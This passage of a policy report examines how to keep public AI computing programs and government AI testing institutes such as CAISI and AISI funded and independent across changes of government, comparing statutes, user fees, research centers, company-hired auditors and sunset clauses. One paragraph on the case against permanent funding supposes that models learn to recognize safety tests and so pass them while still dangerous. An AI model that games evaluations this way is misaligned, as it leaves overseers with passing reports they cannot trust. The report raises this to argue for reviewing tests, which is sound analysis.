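*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, examined about 500 AI supercomputers and found that the performance of the leading ones doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025, which means it grew about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated that the total computing used to train leading models grew faster, by four to five times a year, partly because developers trained each model for longer.

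| Years since purchase | Relative size if leaders grow 2.5 times a year | 3 times | 4.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 33% | 22% |
| 2 | 16% | 11% | 5% |
| 3 | 6% | 4% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 0.4% | 0.05% |

The 2.5 figure is the fairest comparison for a cluster because it compares hardware with hardware. At that rate, a public cluster keeps about 1/16 of its relative size after three years, rather than 1/27. The trend may have sped up or slowed since 2025, but public clusters would fare badly at any plausible rate.

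A steady budget would not keep a public program level with the leading machines. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of those machines grew 2.5-fold a year while their cost grew about 1.9-fold, so each dollar bought roughly 30% more computing every year. If an agency spent the same amount on new chips each year, its yearly purchase would shrink, relative to the leading machines, to about a seventh of its original size after three years. To keep up, NAIRR's $30 million would have to grow to about $200 million in three years and $740 million in five. The British government's 2025 plan would expand the AI Research Resource twentyfold by 2030, but at that rate the leading machines would grow almost a hundredfold in the same five years.

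No legislature is likely to approve increases like these, and most researchers don't need them. Someone studying how models represent facts can learn a lot from a model that is small by commercial standards. The Edinburgh computer will mainly serve fields such as aircraft engineering, flood defense and medicine, where researchers need a computer fast enough for their problem, even if it is much smaller than OpenAI's. If its opening slips by two and a half years, the same money buys about twice as much computing, and Parsons noted that the wait gave programmers time to adapt widely used software to the new kind of machine. Size relative to the computers of AI companies matters most to people who study the behavior of the largest models, including many safety researchers.

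Aging hardware also makes these programs easier to cut. A program that owns its computers has to ask legislators for a large sum every few years to replace them, and no existing contract guarantees the money. Legislators can refuse without shutting down the current computers, and they may have left office by the time those computers are too slow to be worth the cost of their electricity.

### Renting, donations and state programs

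Renting from a cloud company avoids most of these problems because the agency needs no building and the company replaces the chips. But the agency loses rented capacity when it stops paying, whereas it can keep using an installed computer through a bad budget year if it can pay for power and staff. A multiyear contract would make a sudden cut harder but would commit the agency to one supplier.

NAIRR's budget is also too small to rent many chips. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, or about $22,000 a year for a chip that runs constantly, the whole $30 million would rent about 1,370 chips for a year. If each team needed eight to load a trillion-parameter model, 171 of the 900 teams could work at once.

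Donated computing is cheaper for the government and has survived better so far, though its record is short. NAIRR's partners include Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, and their contributions kept the pilot going when it had little money of its own. The contributions also gave a Republican administration a reason to like a program that began under Biden. Although Congress cannot cut these donations, the companies can end them without a vote or a public explanation.

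Donations threaten researchers' independence the most. A researcher who uses OpenAI's credits to look for dangerous behavior in OpenAI's models depends on the company that the results might embarrass. Even if the company never interferes, the researcher has a reason to choose a less awkward topic. The conflict is smaller when the donor is a chipmaker like Nvidia, which gains little from hiding faults in one customer's model. In one such project, NSF put in $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for AI models and tools that the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, is developing for scientists. Cloud rental falls somewhere in between, because the government is a paying customer but the biggest cloud companies also develop AI models or own shares in companies that do.

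States could protect researchers' access to computing from a hostile president. California's 2025 law on advanced AI set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, so California began with the same kind of unfunded promise that Britain cancelled. New York's Empire AI had over $400 million from the state, universities and private donors when Governor Kathy Hochul announced it in 2024, and the universities that share the computer have a direct interest in keeping it.

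State programs are vulnerable too, because nearly every state has to balance its budget and a recession can force cuts even if the governor supports the program. A state program doesn't depend on Washington, or on AI companies if the state owns the chips, but it may serve only that state's researchers. In August 2026 NSF announced a $100 million program to help pay for state and regional hubs, which would give more governors and senators a stake in public computing. The program would also tie the states' computers to NSF's budget, which the White House wants to cut by more than half.

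## Which arrangements would keep AI testing funded when governments change?

CAISI exists because of a commerce secretary's decision and AISI because of decisions by British ministers, so a new government could close either one without passing a law. Six arrangements could make testing programs harder to cancel. A good arrangement would keep staff and money in place through a change of government (continuity), let testers report results that officials or companies dislike (independence), and let them drop tests that no longer work (adaptability).

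### A founding statute

Lewis estimates that agencies Congress creates by law face about half the usual yearly risk of ending. Congress has not passed such a law for CAISI, but members have written three versions.

The bill that the House Science Committee unanimously approved in June 2026 would authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Roll Call reported that the chairman, Brian Babin, favored a higher amount but did not want it to endanger the bill. In February, Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would create the center and shared facilities for testing AI. According to congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation, most of the act's activities are voluntary and the testing facilities would end after seven years.

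The most ambitious version is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released for comment in June. It would authorize $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. CAISI could pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, and the draft would remove NIST's limit of 15 such hires. CAISI now reports to the White House informally. The draft would give its director a formal right to join any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council.

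None of these is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Like the NAIRR bills, any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse.

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not guarantee money or a director. Congress could authorize $100 million a year and still appropriate only $10 million. The June draft would require the commerce secretary to appoint a director within three months but sets no term of office, so the secretary could replace that person at will. Even a fixed term gives limited protection. In August 2025 Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, less than halfway through a four-year term.

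Congress can also write weaknesses into the law. The June draft would bar the center from publishing information a company had shared unless the company agreed. This might persuade companies to share more, but a center that found a dangerous fault might need the developer's permission to describe it. The draft would also give the center 27 duties, including listing the occupations that need AI training. An office with about 33 people could not do all of them well, and a later director could not drop any without breaking the law.

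### Money that lasts more than a year

Congress can let an agency keep an appropriation until the agency spends it, which protects the money from lapsing and from pocket rescissions. The June draft would do this for CAISI if appropriators agreed. But CAISI probably has this protection already, because Congress usually puts no expiration date on NIST's laboratory money. The protection also does little for CAISI, which gets $10 million and needs all of it each year.

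Congress can also appropriate money now for later years, so that opponents have to pass a law to take it away. To protect the Corporation for Public Broadcasting from political pressure, Congress normally funded it two years ahead. The corporation passed federal money to local radio and television stations. In July 2025, at Trump's request, Congress cancelled two years of that money, $1.1 billion, and the corporation announced about a week later that it would close. The Synthetic Fuels Corporation also had billions of dollars in hand when Congress turned against it.

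Multi-year funding can carry an office through one election. Signing contracts quickly protects more of the money but leaves less room to change methods. Suppose Congress gave CAISI $240 million in 2027, or $80 million a year for three years. If the center signed $150 million of contracts with universities and testing firms, opponents could rescind only the other $90 million. But it would have committed most of its money to tests chosen in 2027, and those tests might be useless by 2029.

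### Fees from the companies

User fees are charges that regulated companies pay to fund the agency's review of their products. The best-known American example is the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. In the 1980s, drug companies and AIDS patients complained that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took years to review new drugs, partly because it had too few reviewers. The law let the FDA charge companies in return for a promise to meet review deadlines. The deadlines are now about ten months for most drugs and six for those that could offer a major improvement, counted from when the FDA accepts the application. GAO found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001.

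The Prescription Drug User Fee Act expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, under presidents of both parties, and the next renewal is due by the end of September 2027. Fees now pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's drug review work, and a company pays more than $4 million to submit an application with new clinical data. The companies that pay these fees want the law renewed, and so defend the agency's budget, because the FDA would otherwise have to lay off reviewers and their drugs would be delayed.

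Congress also lets the FDA collect the fees only if the agency's ordinary appropriation stays above a floor that rises with inflation, so legislators cannot use the fees as an excuse to withdraw public money.

The evidence on capture is mixed. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates its deadlines and plans with the companies that pay the fees. Until 2002 it could spend the fees on faster reviews but not on monitoring drugs already on sale. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems later. FDA officials disputed some of the data. The same year, Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn had caused the loss of at most about 56,000. The fees probably did more good than harm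 overall, but reviewers seem to make more mistakes near a deadline.

The Office of Thrift Supervision had a much worse record. This federal regulator was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and banks could switch to a different regulator by changing their charters. The largest bank it supervised, Washington Mutual, supplied 12% to 15% of the office's revenue and collapsed in 2008. Congress voted to abolish the office two years later.

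AI testing would depend on even fewer payers. Suppose six companies shared an $80 million testing budget equally:

| | Cost to each company | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Six companies pay everything | $13.3 million | 17% |
| One leaves and the other five cover the gap | $16 million | 20% |
| Congress pays $30 million and six companies pay the rest | $8.3 million | 10% |

Large companies could easily afford this. One that spent $10 billion on AI over three years would pay about 0.4% of its yearly spending. The danger is that each company would supply a larger share of the center's money than Washington Mutual supplied to its regulator. A flat yearly fee would be safer than a charge per test, which would reward companies for submitting fewer models.

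The June draft would allow such fees, and it is stronger than the drug law in one respect: CAISI could spend its fees without annual permission from appropriators, which the FDA needs. But the draft doesn't require the director to set fees, so a director who wanted a smaller center could decline to charge any. Something similar happened at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is funded by the Federal Reserve instead of Congress. In February 2025 its new acting director told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter, and in July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

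Drug companies have a strong reason to keep the FDA's reviewers employed because they cannot sell a drug without the agency's approval, whereas AI companies can release a model whether or not CAISI tests it. Fees would lead AI companies to defend the testing only if the law gave them something in return, such as a federal test that replaced several state ones or that federal agencies required before buying a model.

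### A home in a laboratory or research center

The government could move testing into a national laboratory or set up a federally funded research and development center, which does long-term research for one agency under contract. Universities, nonprofits or companies run these centers, which include 16 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories. The nonprofit MITRE already runs a cybersecurity center of this kind for NIST.

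This arrangement would solve CAISI's hiring problem, because the contractor employs the staff and does not have to follow civil service pay rules. The staff also stay when an administration changes. The contract normally runs for up to five years, and before renewing it the agency has to review whether it still needs the center. Testers would work beside people who know about nuclear weapons, biology or computer security, and could move to another project when theirs ended.

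Research centers do close or lose their status. The government had 74 of them in 1969 and has had about 42 in recent years. Some that lost their status carried on as ordinary nonprofits or university laboratories, so the drop in their number doesn't show how many research teams broke up.

A contract can also fail in ways that a government office does not. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) contracts with MITRE to run a public catalog of software flaws that security teams around the world rely on. In April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day, and CISA extended it at the last moment. Congress had left the program dependent on a contract renewal, and supporters responded by seeking a statute. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* that lawmakers planned to use the annual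 defense bill to write CISA's role into law.

This option is weaker on independence. The agency that pays for the work decides what the center studies and can often decide what it publishes. In a weapons laboratory, much of the work would be secret. The Energy Department also works with AI companies on the Genesis Mission, so its laboratories would test models that the department wants its scientists to use.

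### Auditors that the companies hire

AI companies can also pay outside auditors directly, without government money. They are starting to do this under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pact that AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026. The six companies due to hire auditors by December 31 are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, according to Reuters. The minimum standards are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have a common standard. The Accord costs taxpayers almost nothing, but it depends on the companies' goodwill and one president's interest.

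A bill that Obernolte and Trahan drew from their June draft would make outside checks compulsory. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte introduced in July, defines two groups of companies by their revenue and AI spending over three years:

| | Revenue | AI spending | What the company would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published safety rules |
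| Very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether those rules are good enough |

A verifier would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least every six months. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House referred the bill to two committees in July and lists no later action.

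Companies would pay for the testing, so a new Congress would have no appropriation to cut. But an administration could still block the stronger check, the duty to hire a verifier. That duty begins one year after the government licenses the first verifier, so it would never take effect if officials never issued a license. The yearly audit requires no license and would go ahead.

Auditors who depend on their clients have a poor history. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work there. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding its debts. The FRONTIER Act would bar a company from having a financial interest in its yearly auditor or making the auditor's pay depend on the results. But the company would still choose its auditor and could switch to a friendlier one the next year.

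AI companies could pay into a common pool that funds audits, with CAISI choosing who audits whom. A field experiment in India suggests this would be a better design. Esther Duflo and three colleagues studied 473 factories in Gujarat that had to pay outside auditors to measure their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had a second team recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories then polluted less. The study changed several things at once, so random assignment may not explain all of the improvement.

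Supporters of the FRONTIER Act value its flexibility. Fathom, a group that advocates independent checks on AI, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods, whereas a statute would lock in one method. The bill would also require the government to revoke a verifier's license if its methods became obsolete. But competition can weaken verification, because companies may prefer the least demanding verifier.

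Insurers might have better incentives, since they lose money when an accident happens. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers make their customers safer. Insurance can make a company careless, because someone else pays for its mistakes. An insurer can offset this by inspecting the company, charging more for bad practices or refusing to cover it. But insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers, or do only superficial checks.

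Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concluded that insurance could improve safety at the leading AI developers, but only if the government required it. The requirement should cover catastrophic risks, encourage the creation of a specialized insurer that the developers might own together, and stop any developer from insuring itself. Nobody has tried this for AI, and insurers have little accident data for setting prices.

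### Many testers in many places

These arrangements all depend on Washington. Only spreading the work among states, universities and allied governments would keep some testing going if the federal government turned against it. AISI continued to publish tests of American models when CAISI had stopped, which is some evidence for this. AISI also gives away its testing software, so a university can run many of the same tests.

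Independent teams can also check each other's work. If one government suppresses a finding, another may publish it, and ten teams will probably try a wider range of methods than one.

The legal future of state programs is uncertain. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the June draft would override state laws on AI model development for three years. A state could still pay for testing, but it would lose the safety rules that give it a reason to test. Technology companies have lost fights over such an override of state laws in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The June draft and the FRONTIER Act would both let state attorneys general sign up to receive companies' reports of serious safety incidents, so a state could keep watching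 developers after federal officials had lost interest.

The main weakness of dividing testing among many institutions is access to the models. Companies have good security reasons not to send unreleased models to a dozen places, since each is another place they could be stolen from. Universities rarely have the secure computers or the clearances needed to study weapons risks. And if a government divided $80 million equally among eight testers, each would have only about as much as CAISI has now. Two or three well-funded institutes, with universities working on methods and on models that anyone can download, would waste less on duplicated work.

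American officials also cannot count on a foreign institute to answer their questions. AISI works for the British government, and American companies could stop giving it models at any time.

### How the options rank

| Rank | Arrangement | Continuity | Independence | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fees set by law | Strong if companies must pay | Weak without safeguards | Fair |
| 2 | Many testers | Strong for skills, weak for access | Strong | Strong |
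| 3 | Laboratory or research center | Strong for staff | Fair, with much work secret | Strong |
| 4 | Founding statute | Fair | Depends on the text | Weak if the duties are detailed |
| 5 | Multi-year money | Fair, for about one election | Fair | Fair |
| 6 | Auditors that companies hire | Weak while voluntary | Weak | Strong |

This ranking gives the most weight to continuity and is based more on judgment than measurement. Fees come first because drug fees have lasted since 1992 through seven presidencies, though that is one program in an industry that cannot sell its products without the regulator's approval. Having many testers ranks above having a single laboratory mainly because of the British example, also a single case. Hired auditors would move up to third if Congress passed something like the FRONTIER Act and stopped companies from choosing their own auditors.

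The options would have to be adopted in a different order from their ranking, because compulsory fees, ranked first, need a statute, ranked fourth. An administration that wanted to protect testing without waiting for Congress could start with a research center contract or by giving more work to universities and allied institutes.

### The case against making it last

Some people will object that a new government should be able to end AI testing easily. Republicans promised in 2024 to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and voters elected them. If Biden's officials had protected their AI testing institute with long contracts and its own income, they would have overruled those voters.

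This objection is stronger against rules than against measurement. A government that wants less regulation still benefits from knowing whether a model helps people build weapons, and the Trump administration kept CAISI for roughly that reason. But choosing what to measure is political too. The American and British governments both dropped bias from their institutes' work in 2025, and each had a right to do so.

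Protected funding could also keep bad tests running as long as good ones. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous ability, and a test catches 90% of those models with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If models learn to recognize the test and it catches only 30% of the dangerous ones, a model that passes has about a 7% chance. That is not much better than the 10% chance for an untested model, yet officials would still see reports that it had passed.

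Protected money would keep paying for a test that no longer finds anything, and the people who run the test would have a reason to defend it. Licensed verifiers could lobby to keep an outdated audit, as corn growers have lobbied to keep ethanol subsidies. The federal government spent about $450 million on magnetohydrodynamics in this way.

The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which ends a program on a set date unless legislators renew it. Under the one in the June draft, CAISI's legal basis and the companies' duty to publish safety rules would end three years after the draft became law. If Congress passed it in 2027, they would need renewal in 2030, under a president who took office in January 2029.

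A sunset reverses the advantage that a statute normally gives. Opponents usually have to pass a law to abolish an agency, but after a sunset they need only block one. Suppose each renewal has an 80% chance of passing:

| Law expires every | Renewals needed to last twelve years | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 | 51% |
| 5 years | 2 | 64% |
| 6 years | 1 | 80% |

The drug fee law shows that a program can survive regular expiration dates if powerful companies lose money when it lapses. CAISI has no such defenders yet, so a three-year expiration date could easily end it through neglect, even if its tests were good.

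### Protection with review

Congress could make CAISI permanent, with a modest guaranteed budget, and have each required test lapse after two or three years unless outside scientists found that it still worked. A bad test would then end without anyone having to win a vote, and CAISI's specialists would still be there to build a better one.

The law would need to leave technical details to people who can tighten or loosen them. The FRONTIER Act does this only in part, because it applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing, the law would not cover those models unless Congress changed it.

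Congress and the companies could share the funding. If Congress paid $30 million of an $80 million budget and companies paid the rest into a pool, losing one company would cut the budget by about 10%, and a hostile Congress could cut it by 38%. Either loss would hurt, but the center could keep its most important specialists. A floor like the one in the drug law would discourage Congress from withdrawing its share. Having CAISI, rather than the companies, choose outside auditors would deal with the worst conflict of interest.

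A review every five or six years would give voters and legislators a regular chance to change course. GAO could do it, and the FRONTIER Act would already require GAO to report each year on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. The reviewers should ask whether testers found faults that companies had missed, whether companies fixed them, and whether later incidents involved models that had passed the tests.

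Reviews often change nothing, because legislators can ignore them. Congress faced a similar problem with closing military bases, since every member wanted to save the one at home. Between 1988 and 2005 it used five commissions, whose lists of recommended closures took effect unless Congress voted to reject the whole list. An AI testing law could work similarly. If reviewers found that the center was failing, their plan to reorganize or close it would take effect unless Congress rejected it within a set time. If they found that it was working, its funding would continue without a renewal vote. Supporters and opponents would then both have a reason to care about the quality of the review. A president could still try to fill the panel with allies, so Congress would have to split the appointments between the parties.
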